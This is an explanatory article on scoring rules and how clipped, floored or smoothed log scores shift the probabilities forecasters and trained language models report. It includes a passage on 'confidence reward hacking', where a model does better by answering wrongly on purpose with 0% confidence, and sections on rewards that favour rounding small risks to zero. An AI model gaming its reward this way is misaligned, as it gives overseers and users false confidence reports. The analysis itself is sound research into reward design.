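# How clipped and truncated scoring rules distort the probabilities AI systems learn to report

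## What is a scoring rule, and why are scores clipped?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and the outcome that followed, and returns a number grading the forecast. Weather forecasters have used scoring rules since the mid-twentieth century. Some teachers mark exams with them, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants. AI developers use the same formulas to test whether a language model's stated confidence can be trusted, and to reward the model during training for stating it well.

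The logarithmic score, one of the most popular scoring rules, can return minus infinity, so people who use it in practice tend to alter it slightly, often with a single line of code that they don't discuss. Depending on the change, it can affect which stated probability gives a forecaster the best expected score, especially close to 0% and 100%.

### One forecast, scored twice

Suppose an engineer says there is a 2% chance that a server fails today. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the engineer gave to what happened. If the server fails, that probability is 0.02 and the score is ln 0.02, or −3.91. If the server stays up, the probability is 0.98 and the score is ln 0.98, or −0.02. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. Log loss is the log score with its sign flipped, so lower is better.

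The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a failure counting as 1 and a quiet day as 0. It is a loss, so lower scores are better. The 2% forecast scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 if the server fails and 0.02² = 0.0004 if it does not. Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the rule for forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The original version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no event it is always twice the score defined here.

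The two rules behave differently at extreme probabilities. If the engineer had said 0.01% and the server had then failed, the log score would have dropped from −3.91 to −9.21, while the Brier loss would have risen only from 0.9604 to 0.9998. This sensitivity is the main reason to use the log score despite its awkwardness. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

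### When honesty pays

The engineer may not think the chance is 2%, so we distinguish the probability the forecaster holds (the belief, p) from the probability the forecaster states (the report, q). Brier was already worried about the gap between them. He complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" because the effect of a forecast on the score is often easier to analyze than the weather.

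A forecaster who wants a good score cannot know the outcome in advance, but can work out the expected score of any report. This is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by belief:

expected score of q = p × (score if the event happens) + (1 − p) × (score if it does not)

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the belief itself. A proper rule is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse, and *weakly proper* if some other report ties with the belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Neyman, for one, uses "proper" for what most of the literature calls strictly proper.

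A rule that always gives a score of zero is trivially weakly proper, because no report can score better than an honest one. The zero-one score is a more useful example. It depends only on whether the reported probability fell on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a rule cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of its threshold. An engineer who believes an event has a 2% chance gets the same score for reporting 40% as for reporting 2%, so she has no incentive to lie but also none to report her exact belief.

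The log score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p. The expected score therefore rises until the report equals the belief, then falls. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on noisy AI judges, proves the same result for log loss by checking that the curve has a single lowest point. A belief of exactly 0 leaves only ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0, and a belief of exactly 1 leaves only ln(q), which is highest at q = 1.

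For the Brier score there is no need for calculus. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term. The second is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper too. This squared distance is also the expected penalty for misreporting. Rounding a 2% belief down to zero adds an expected penalty of only 0.0004, which gives the forecaster little incentive not to round.

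Absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, fails to reward honest reporting, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 0% if p is below one half and 100% if p is above it. Deriving this is an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes. For an engineer who believes the probability is 2%, the expected results are as follows.

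| Report | Log score (higher is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1% | −0.1020 | 0.0197 | 0.0296 |
| 2% | −0.0980 | 0.0196 | 0.0392 |
| 5% | −0.1102 | 0.0205 | 0.0680 |

Neyman gives an example of the same failure with three outcomes. A friend believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and her payment is the probability she reported for the weather that occurs. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports her beliefs honestly and 0.70 if she says sun is certain, so this seemingly sensible rule rewards exaggeration.

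### Learning to report

The same mathematics applies to a language model, even if it doesn't hold a belief or pick a report with the score in mind, as the forecaster so far has been assumed to do. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model produce many outputs, score each one, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the result as a model whose outputs "have high reward on average". If the output includes a probability, training pushes the model towards whichever probability gets the highest average score.

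Suppose a model reads server logs, and the server fails on 20 of 1,000 mornings whose logs the model cannot tell apart. Under the Brier score, always forecasting 2% on these mornings gives an average loss of 0.0196, while always forecasting 0% gives 0.0200, so training favors 2%. Under absolute error, forecasting 0% gives about half the loss of forecasting 2%, so training favors 0%. The model can learn to report 0% without intending to deceive anyone. In this example, the frequency of failure among cases the model treats alike serves as its belief. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about answers to questions. Once a model has given an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which.

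In practice, training follows a noisy estimate of the average score and may stop well short of the best report, and a difference of 0.0004 is easily lost in the noise. Models also often state confidence in whole percentages. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, well-designed rewards then favor one of the two available values on either side of the true probability. For a true probability of 0.4%, those values are 0% and 1%, and a model can easily end up reporting 0%.

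### The trouble with minus infinity

Gneiting and Raftery explicitly allow a score of minus infinity when a forecaster gives zero probability to what happens. In theory this infinite penalty does no harm, because honest forecasters never report 0% for an event they think possible. In practice some forecasters do, because people round and software can output an exact zero.

If a forecaster makes 999 excellent forecasts but gives a 0% chance to one event that happens, their mean log score is minus infinity. A forecaster who made that mistake a hundred times would get the same score, so the average can't rank the two. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) handled "the rare statement of zero probability" by raising every expert's probability to at least 0.0001. The problem is worse with language models, because their stated confidence can cluster near certainty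 over a long task. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores AI agents on such tasks, clips all reports to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before taking a logarithm.

Paying forecasters by their scores raises a similar difficulty. With the Brier score, a sponsor can add a constant so that no forecaster ever owes money. (Neyman adds 2 to the version that sums over outcomes.) No constant is large enough for the log score, which has no lower bound, so somebody would have to be willing to lose an unlimited amount.

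Training by gradients breaks because the slope of the logarithm grows without limit as its input approaches zero, so one confident mistake can produce an infinite adjustment to the model. According to the documentation of *BCELoss*, the log loss function in the standard machine-learning library PyTorch, even a correct report of certainty is a problem. The formula multiplies zero by the infinite logarithm for the outcome that did not occur, and the result is undefined.

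The log score causes a further problem when developers also reward a model for correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, plus the log score of the model's stated confidence. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose. If the Brier loss replaces the log score, the honest answer earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the incentive to fail disappears. Damani and colleagues prove that this fix works for the Brier score and can be made to work for any bounded proper rule. Giving the log term less weight does not fully remove the incentive, because the log penalty still outweighs the reward for correctness when the chance of being right is small enough. Tan and colleagues call this behavior confidence reward hacking and found it in experiments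 on practical datasets.

Many people drop the log score altogether. Others keep it but put a bound on it, partly because they value its sensitivity to small probabilities and partly because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. No other proper rule has this second property when there are more than two possible answers. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) points out that under the Brier score, a student can put more probability on the right answer than a classmate and still get a lower mark, which students are likely to call unfair. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) offers a statistical justification for bounding the log score, which is that some recorded outcomes are wrong.

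### Three ways to bound the score

People use "clipped log loss" loosely for three different operations. In the pseudocode, `q` is the reported probability of the event, `r` is the probability the report gives to what happened (`q` if the event occurs, `1 - q` if not), and `eps`, or ε, is the small probability at which the bound takes effect.

*Report clipping* moves the report into a range before scoring it:

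`q = min(max(q, eps), 1 - eps); score = log(q if happened else 1 - q)`

*Score flooring* computes the score from the raw report and then limits how bad it can be. Capping a loss is the same thing with the sign flipped:

`score = max(log(r), log(eps))`

*Smoothing* adds a constant to the probability, or mixes the report with a uniform forecast:

`score = log(r + eps)`  or  `score = log((1 - 2*eps)*r + eps)`

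If the engineer again reports 2% and ε is 0.05, the gaps between them are easy to see, though this ε is far larger than most people would choose.

| Operation | Server fails | Server stays up |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.912 | −0.020 |
| Report clipping | −2.996 | −0.051 |
| Score flooring | −2.996 | −0.020 |
| Smoothing by adding ε | −2.659 | +0.030 |
| Smoothing by mixing | −2.688 | −0.070 |

Clipping and flooring give the same score when the server fails. When it doesn't fail, clipping scores the engineer's 2% report as if it were 5%, while flooring scores it as 2%. Adding ε makes the probabilities of failure and no failure sum to 1.10, which leads to a positive log score that should be impossible. Mixing avoids this by scaling down the original probabilities before adding to them, so that they still sum to 1.

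Standard software uses all three methods. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* clips the report, PyTorch floors the logarithm at −100, and TensorFlow's *tf.compat.v1.losses.log_loss* and PaddlePaddle's *log_loss* add a constant, by default 0.0000001 in TensorFlow and 0.0001 in PaddlePaddle. For a report of 0% on an event that happens, PyTorch therefore gives a loss of 100, TensorFlow about 16.1 and PaddlePaddle about 9.2. In scikit-learn, from version 1.2, the default bound depends on the numerical precision of the data, so the loss for the same report is about 36 in 64-bit numbers and about 16 in 32-bit numbers. Two teams could publish "log loss" for identical forecasts and differ by a factor of ten on the worst errors.

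The word "clipped" is sometimes used for a floor on the score. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from decision trees, describes the probability of the true class as "clipped below" at 10⁻¹⁵. This changes only the probability of the outcome that occurred, so it sets a floor on the score of about −34.5. The difference between clipping the forecast and putting a floor on the score hardly matters when ε is this small, but people also use much larger values. FluSight, the flu-forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used max(−10, log p), according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. That floor takes effect at a probability of about 0.005%, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the truncated score is no longer proper.

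Training rewards for language models differ in the same way. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to forecast events, describes a log reward with a floor at a probability of 0.001 as an alternative to a Brier reward, which needs no floor. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips the model's stated confidence to between ε and 1 − ε, then rescales the result so that the reward runs from −1 to 1.

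## Does clipping the report keep honesty optimal?

For a yes-or-no event, report clipping never makes a dishonest report better than an honest one, but it gives many reports the same score. With three or more possible outcomes, whether honesty stays optimal depends on how the scorer makes the clipped probabilities add up to 1 again.

### The proof for two outcomes

Let c be the report q after clipping to between ε and 1 − ε. The score depends only on c, so the expected score is the ordinary expected log score with c in place of q. As section 1 showed, this rises as c approaches p from either side. If the belief p is inside the range, an honest report gives c = p, and every other report gives a different c and a lower expected score.

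If the belief is below ε, c cannot equal it, and the expected score falls as c rises from ε to 1 − ε, so c = ε is best. An honest report produces that value, but so does every other report from 0 to ε. The same reasoning applies symmetrically to beliefs above 1 − ε. The clipped log score is therefore weakly proper.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves the central step in a lemma, which states that expected log loss over the clipped range is lowest at the point nearest the belief. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves that clipping the report turns any strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event into a weakly proper one, assuming the rule is differentiable. The Brier score behaves like the log score here.

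The engineer who believes there is a 2% chance of a server failure would have these expected log scores with ε set to 0.05.

| Report | No clipping | Clipped at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | −0.1102 |
| 2% | −0.0980 | −0.1102 |
| 5% | −0.1102 | −0.1102 |
| 10% | −0.1493 | −0.1493 |

The first three reports get the same score whatever the server does, because clipping turns them all into 5%.

Clipping also weakens the incentive to report beliefs slightly above ε honestly. If ε is 0.01 instead, a 2% belief is inside the range, and 2% is the only optimal report. But rounding it down to 0% adds an average of only 0.004 to the engineer's penalty, which would be infinite on average without clipping. That small increase is still about ten times what the same rounding would add under the Brier score.

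### Counting the people who use the forecast

The same result seems less like a technicality when we consider the people who act on forecasts. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her loss is 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, her loss is 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. When the chance of rain is p, her expected loss is 2 − p with the umbrella and 4p without it, so she should take it when p is above 2/5, her decision threshold.

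Alice loses at least 1 whenever it rains, whatever she does, so that loss doesn't affect her choice. Without it, she loses 3 by leaving the umbrella on a wet day and 2 by carrying it on a dry one. Dividing each loss by their total gives 3/5 and 2/5. Any choice between acting and not acting can be simplified in the same way, so that a user with threshold t loses 1 − t by not acting when the event happens and t by acting when it doesn't.

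Scoring a weather forecaster by Alice's losses alone would give a weakly proper rule, because every forecast above 40% sends her out with the umbrella and every forecast below 40% sends her out without it. Most forecasts have many possible users, though, and their thresholds differ. The threshold weight w(t) says how much to count mistakes by users whose threshold is t. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above the report q failed to act. If it does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q acted for nothing. Adding up their losses gives

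loss if the event happens = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt

loss if it does not = ∫ from 0 to q of t w(t) dt.

With a few degenerate exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to 1966, when researchers were looking for honest ways to mark students' stated probabilities. Schervish generalized it in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible version of the proof.

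A constant weight of 2 gives losses of (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) cancels one factor in each integral and leaves −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is log loss. The two rules therefore differ in how much weight they give to mistakes at each threshold t.

| Rule | Weight at a 1% threshold | Weight at 10% | Weight at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 101 | 11.1 | 4 |
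| Log, report clipped at 5% | 0 | 11.1 | 4 |

The log weight grows so fast near zero that thresholds between 0.1% and 1% count for about as much in total as thresholds between 1% and 9%. Under the Brier score, the 0.1% to 1% band holds less than 1% of the total weight. The penalty for a wrong 0% is infinite under the log score because every user with a threshold near zero failed to act, and the combined weight on those thresholds is infinite.

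Clipping the report is the same as setting w to zero below ε and above 1 − ε. If the event happens, the first integral runs only from c to 1 − ε and equals ln(1 − ε) − ln c. This is the clipped log loss, −ln c, minus the small loss that clipping imposes on even a perfect report. That small loss is the same for every report, so it doesn't affect which report is best. A user whose threshold is below ε could lose a great deal by following the forecast, and the forecaster's score would not change.

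The threshold picture also gives the size of the penalty for a dishonest report. A user does worse by relying on the report q instead of the belief p only if the user's threshold t falls between them, since otherwise both numbers lead to the same action. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* shows that the expected loss for such a user is the distance between p and t. The forecaster's expected penalty is therefore the sum of these distances, weighted by w(t), over all thresholds between p and q. With w = 2, the penalty is (q − p)², which section 1 derived for the Brier score by algebra. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, a score is strictly proper if its weight is positive almost everywhere. With ε at 1%, there is no weight between 0% and 0.5%, so a forecaster who believes 0.5% can report 0% without penalty.

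How much this matters depends on whether anyone acts at the missing thresholds. Levinstein considers the chance that a house burns down in the next year. The owner would make very different insurance decisions at 1% and 0.01%, but could treat the house as safe at either one in a million or one in ten million. Clipping at one in a million would therefore lose nothing the owner needs, while clipping at 1% would remove the range in which the insurance decision falls. A designer who is unsure where users' thresholds lie can cap the weight on thresholds near zero instead of removing it.

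Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is an extreme case because it puts all its weight on a single threshold of 50%. It is also very common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and at two of the three, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers used accuracy. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows how much information accuracy can discard. It combines reports of 30% and 80% using a range of standard formulas, and the combined probabilities it lists run from 55% to 86%. Four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a 50% threshold, so they get the same accuracy score.

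### When only some thresholds matter

A scorer who knows which decisions depend on a forecast can clip predictions on purpose. Critics of the Brier score in medicine had complained that it averages over decision thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by clipping predictions to the range of thresholds clinicians consider. They then subtract the loss a perfect prediction would incur after the same clipping, so that a perfect prediction scores zero.

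Flores and colleagues tested the method on predictions of breast cancer risk. Guidelines often recommend the drug tamoxifen to patients whose risk is above some threshold, but they disagree on the threshold. An older standard uses 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force uses 3%, and 2% is also common in the literature. The researchers compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were existing logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and one of these had an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

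| Model | Brier loss | Log loss | Brier loss, 1.66%–3% only | Log loss, 1.66%–3% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model ranked last on ordinary Brier loss, with a loss 58% higher than that of the other models, but first within the clinical range, where its Brier loss was 18% lower and its log loss 20% lower. The rankings differed because its errors grew steeply at higher thresholds, where nobody makes a decision about tamoxifen. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not alter the ranking. The study uses one dataset, and the other three models have the same scores at the reported precision, so it is better evidence that the choice of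 range can matter than that it usually matters.

A routine clip at 5% would have had the opposite effect, because it would have raised every risk below 5% to 5%, and none of the thresholds in dispute would have counted. The interpretation also assumes, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge, that treatment is equally burdensome for patients who would have developed cancer and for those who would not.

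### Choosing the best report on the forecaster's behalf

The proof for two outcomes is a case of a more general principle. Suppose a scorer transforms each report q into T(q) and scores the result. Honesty remains optimal if, for every belief p, T(p) has the best expected score under p among all the values T can produce. Any other report only replaces T(p) with a value from the same set, so it cannot improve the expected score. If T(p) is not the best value for some belief p, a forecaster with that belief can expect a better score by reporting something else.

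For a yes-or-no event, clipping keeps honest reporting optimal because it moves each belief to the nearest point in the allowed range, which is also the point with the best expected score. Smoothing by mixing does not keep honesty optimal. With ε at 0.05, it turns a report of 30% into 32%, so an engineer who believes 30% would have to report about 27.8% to be scored on 30%.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, use the principle to repair improper rules. For example, absolute error rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0% or 100%. If the scorer does the rounding, forecasters no longer need to exaggerate. The result is the zero-one score, which is weakly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting point this out in response to blog posts that had called the score improper, but they agree that it has serious limitations as a measure of performance.

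The transformed report can be an action instead of a probability. The scorer works out the best action for someone who believes the forecast, then uses the loss from that action as the forecaster's score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives a two-line proof that this produces a proper rule for almost any decision problem. Scoring a forecaster by what happens to Alice and her umbrella is one example.

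### Three or more outcomes

Suppose the engineer must now predict whether the server will fail, slow down or run normally, and believes the chances are 0.5%, 30% and 69.5%. The scorer requires every probability to be at least 1%. Raising the probability of failure to 1% brings the total to 100.5%. This problem doesn't arise with two outcomes, because clipping lowers the larger probability by as much as it raises the smaller one. The obvious remedy for three outcomes is to divide each probability by the new total, 1.005.

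Clipping the report this way means honesty is no longer optimal. The engineer can expect a better score by reporting a 0% chance of failure and scaling up the other two chances to about 30.15% and 69.85%. The scorer raises the zero to 1%, which brings the total to 101%, so it divides by a larger number than it would for the honest report.

| Method | Report for failure | Scored: failure | Scored: slowdown | Scored: normal |
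|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise, then divide | 0.5% (honest) | 0.995% | 29.851% | 69.154% |
| Raise, then divide | 0% | 0.990% | 29.852% | 69.158% |
| Best available report | 0.5% or 0% | 1.000% | 29.849% | 69.151% |

Dividing lowers the probability of failure back below the 1% minimum, by an amount that depends on the report. Reporting 0% lowers it the most and brings all three scored probabilities slightly closer to what the engineer believes.

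The size of the gain follows from the log score. Let δ be the engineer's belief in the unlikely outcome, with δ below ε and every other probability above it. Moving δ onto the other outcomes multiplies their probabilities by 1/(1 − δ), which adds −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), or about δ − δ²/2, to the expected score. Against this, the total that the scorer divides by rises from 1 + ε − δ to 1 + ε. This costs ln(1 + ε) − ln(1 + ε − δ), or about δ − εδ + δ²/2. The difference is

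gain from reporting 0 ≈ δ(ε − δ).

For δ = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, the gain is about 0.000025 per forecast. This is the largest possible gain for that ε, since δ(ε − δ) peaks at δ = ε/2.

A human forecaster would never notice such a small gain, and noise would usually obscure it when training a language model. But the gain grows quickly with the number of unlikely outcomes. If k outcomes each have probability δ, reporting 0 for all of them gains roughly k² times as much as with one such outcome, as long as kε is small. On a ten-option question with nine options at 0.5% each, the exact gain is 0.0018, more than seventy times the gain with one unlikely option. The incentive is always to round the probabilities of the unlikely outcomes down to 0.

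The general principle shows how to repair the method. The scorer needs the best report q for belief p in which every entry is at least ε, so the task is to maximize the sum of p_i ln q_i under that limit, with the entries adding up to 1. (This is possible only if ε is no more than 1 divided by the number of outcomes.) Moving a tiny amount h of probability from outcome j to outcome i changes the expected score by

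h(p_i/q_i − p_j/q_j).

At the best report no such move can help. The ratio p_i/q_i must therefore be the same number, λ, for every outcome above the minimum. For an outcome at the minimum, p_i/ε can be at most λ, or else it would pay to raise that outcome's probability. One formula covers both cases:

q_i = max(ε, p_i/λ),

where λ is whatever number makes the entries sum to 1. The scorer cannot see the belief, so it applies this formula to the probabilities that the forecaster states. In the example, the two larger probabilities have to shrink from a total of 0.995 to 0.99, so λ = 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. If dividing by λ takes another entry below ε, the scorer sets that entry to ε as well and recalculates λ. With two outcomes the formula reduces to ordinary clipping.

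The failure probability now stays at exactly 1% whether the engineer reports 0.5% or 0%, so the engineer gains nothing by understating it. The other two probabilities still affect the score. Reporting 0%, 30% and 70% would score slightly worse on average than the honest report, because it changes the odds between a slowdown and a normal day.

The repair has to match the score. For the Brier score, the best available report is the nearest one in ordinary distance, found by subtracting the same amount from each larger probability instead of dividing. That gives 1%, 29.75% and 69.25%, where the log version gives 1%, 29.85% and 69.15%. Using the log version with the Brier score would bring back a small incentive to misreport. Skipping the division and taking the logarithm of the raised probability limits how low the score can go, which creates its own incentives to misreport.

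### What settles a tie

When several reports get the same score, a forecaster has no scoring incentive to choose the honest one. People then often report out of habit. Someone used to whole percentages may round any chance below 1% down to zero, and with ε at 1%, rounding doesn't change their score. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 in its experiments for numerical stability, so a method that produces a probability of one in a million gets the same log loss as one that produces one in a thousand.

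Even a weak side incentive can also decide between reports that score the same. Suppose an engineer believes the chance of failure is 0.5%, and her manager likes confident forecasts. Under the ordinary log score, reporting 0.1% would lower her expected score by about 0.004, which could outweigh a small reward for sounding sure. If reports are clipped at 1%, 0.1% and 0.5% get the same score, so any reward for sounding sure is enough to make her report 0.1%. Her colleagues should then read a report of 0.1% as meaning only "1% or less", which doesn't help an overseer who has to act on risks smaller than that.

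A model that learns by following the gradient of its score can get stuck if it starts with reports below ε. In that range, a small change in the report does not change the clipped report, so the gradient is zero, even when an honest report would be far above ε. Suppose the server fails on 30% of mornings with a certain kind of log, and the model starts out reporting 0.1% for them. With ε at 1%, its average score is −1.39, while an honest report would average −0.61, yet training on these mornings alone leaves the report at 0.1%. Reinforcement learning can raise the report, since it compares the scores of different sampled reports, but only if the model sometimes produces a report above 1%.

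## What does a floor or cap on the score reward?

Flooring the log score at ln ε gives the same worst possible score as clipping the report, but it creates different incentives. With a floor, the engineer gets a better expected score by reporting 0% than by honestly reporting a very small probability, even for some probabilities well above ε.

### Beliefs below the floor

*AlphaBet* proves that its own optional log reward, which has a floor at a probability of 0.001, is not proper. Take a forecaster whose belief p is below 0.001. If the event happens, reports of p and 0 both score ln 0.001, or −6.91. If it does not happen, a report of 0 scores exactly zero, while the honest report scores ln(1 − p), which is slightly negative. The forecaster expects the second case with probability 1 − p, so the gain from reporting 0 is

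−(1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is roughly p itself. For a belief of 0.05%, *AlphaBet*'s floor rewards rounding by about 0.0005 per forecast. The main training runs used the Brier reward instead, so they avoid the problem.

With a floor at 1%, a forecaster who believes an event's probability is below 1% can report 0 without risk. Reporting 0 scores the same as the honest report if the event happens and slightly better if it doesn't. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has no reason to report anything strictly between 0% and 1%, however cautious she is. Under report clipping, the two reports would score the same in either case.

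Clipping the report and putting a floor on the score differ in how they treat the people who use the forecast to decide whether to act. Clipping ignores users whose decision threshold is below ε, whether or not the event happens. A floor ignores them only if the event happens, so the score leaves out their losses from failing to act but still counts their losses from acting unnecessarily. Because the forecaster is penalized for every false alarm she gives these users but not for failing to warn them, her best report is one that never prompts them to act.

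### Beliefs above the floor

A floor also makes reporting 0 cheaper for people whose beliefs are above ε. For a belief between ε and 1 − ε, an honest report has an expected score of −H(p), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A report of 0 scores ln ε with probability p and zero otherwise, which averages −p ln(1/ε). Reporting 0 therefore beats honesty whenever

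p ln(1/ε) < H(p).

When p is small, the second term of H(p) is close to p. Dividing both sides by p leaves ln(1/ε) < ln(1/p) + 1, or

p < e·ε, where e ≈ 2.718.

A floor at 1% therefore distorts reports for beliefs up to about 2.68%. The expected scores with this floor are as follows.

| Belief | Honest report | Report of 0% | Gain from reporting 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.0056 | −0.0046 | 0.0010 |
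| 1% | −0.0560 | −0.0461 | 0.0099 |
| 2% | −0.0980 | −0.0921 | 0.0059 |
| 3% | −0.1347 | −0.1382 | −0.0034 |
| 5% | −0.1985 | −0.2303 | −0.0317 |

When the engineer believes the server has a 2% chance of failing, an honest report scores the same with the floor as without it, whether or not the server fails. The floor still changes the engineer's best choice, because it raises the expected score of reporting 0% from minus infinity to −0.0921, which is higher than the expected score of reporting 2%.

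Lowering her report slightly, from 2% to 1%, reduces her expected score from −0.0980 to −0.1020, because the floor takes effect only below 1%. Below that point the expected score rises again, reaching −0.0921 at a report of 0%. Her best report is therefore 0% until her belief passes 2.68%, when it jumps to match her belief. Someone who reads a report of 0% from a forecaster who maximizes her expected score can conclude only that her belief was below 2.68%. A user who would back up the server at any risk above 1% might skip the backup when the engineer believes the risk is 2%.

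When the believed probability is between ε and e·ε, rounding it down to zero raises the expected score but lowers the actual score whenever the event happens. An engineer who believes 2% and reports 0% gains 0.02 on each day the server stays up and loses 0.69 on each day it fails. She would need about 280 such forecasts before her expected total gain matched one standard deviation of that total, so few people would discover this strategy from their own results, though anyone could work it out from the formula.

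The gain from rounding is largest at a belief of ε, where it is slightly less than ε. For a floor at 1%, the largest gain is 0.00995, about 400 times the largest gain from the raise-then-divide method in section 2. The same formula applies to one unlikely outcome among many if the forecaster scales up the other probabilities in proportion. Rounding several unlikely outcomes to zero gains more. On the ten-option question with nine options at 0.5% each, it adds 0.044 to the expected score, compared with 0.0018 under raise-then-divide.

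How much this matters depends on where the floor is. If the lowest possible score is −B, rounding beliefs below about e^(1−B) to zero improves the expected score. *AlphaBet*'s floor affects beliefs up to 0.27%, and FluSight's floor of −10 would affect beliefs up to about 0.012%. PyTorch's floor of −100 is technically improper too, but only for beliefs below about 10⁻⁴³. A designer can keep a floor and make it harmless in practice by choosing B so that e^(1−B) is smaller than any probability that users care about.

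### Floors in classifier training

At the other extreme, a floor at 25% gives rounding to certainty a better expected score than honest reporting for every belief except 50%, where the two score the same. Machine-learning researchers have used higher bounds. *A novel multi-scale loss function for classification problems in machine learning* (2021) describes a log loss that becomes constant when the classifier gives the labeled class a probability below some value k, to stop an outlier or a mislabeled example from dominating training. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) truncates a related family of losses in the same way and sets k to 0.5 in its experiments.

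At that setting, no two classes can both have a probability above k. Once a classifier has picked a class, moving all the remaining probability onto it lowers the loss if the label matches and leaves the loss unchanged otherwise. The best output therefore puts 100% on the most likely class. That suits a classifier judged only on its top answer, but its outputs are no longer useful as probabilities.

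Floors also affect a model that learns by following the gradient of its score. The model in section 2 that reported 0.1% for a 30% risk got stuck there when reports were clipped at 1%. With a floor at 1% instead, training pushes its report further from the truth, toward zero. On mornings when the server fails, a small change in the report leaves the score at the floor, so the model learns nothing. It learns only from quiet mornings, when a lower report scores slightly better.

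### Why limited losses encourage exaggeration

Neyman notes that multiplying a proper score by a positive number, or adding a constant, keeps it proper. Both changes preserve the ranking of expected scores. A floor can change that ranking because it reduces only the largest losses. A forecaster scored this way has no reason to prefer a loss at the floor to one that would have fallen below it.

Economists have studied the same behavior by asking how people's attitudes to risk affect the probabilities they report under proper scoring rules. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that people who dislike risk report probabilities closer to 50% under the usual proper rules for yes-or-no events, and note that people who like risk report more extreme ones. Their proof assumes that the value a person puts on money changes smoothly. A floor has a sharp corner, so it leaves moderate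 reports unchanged and moves small ones to zero.

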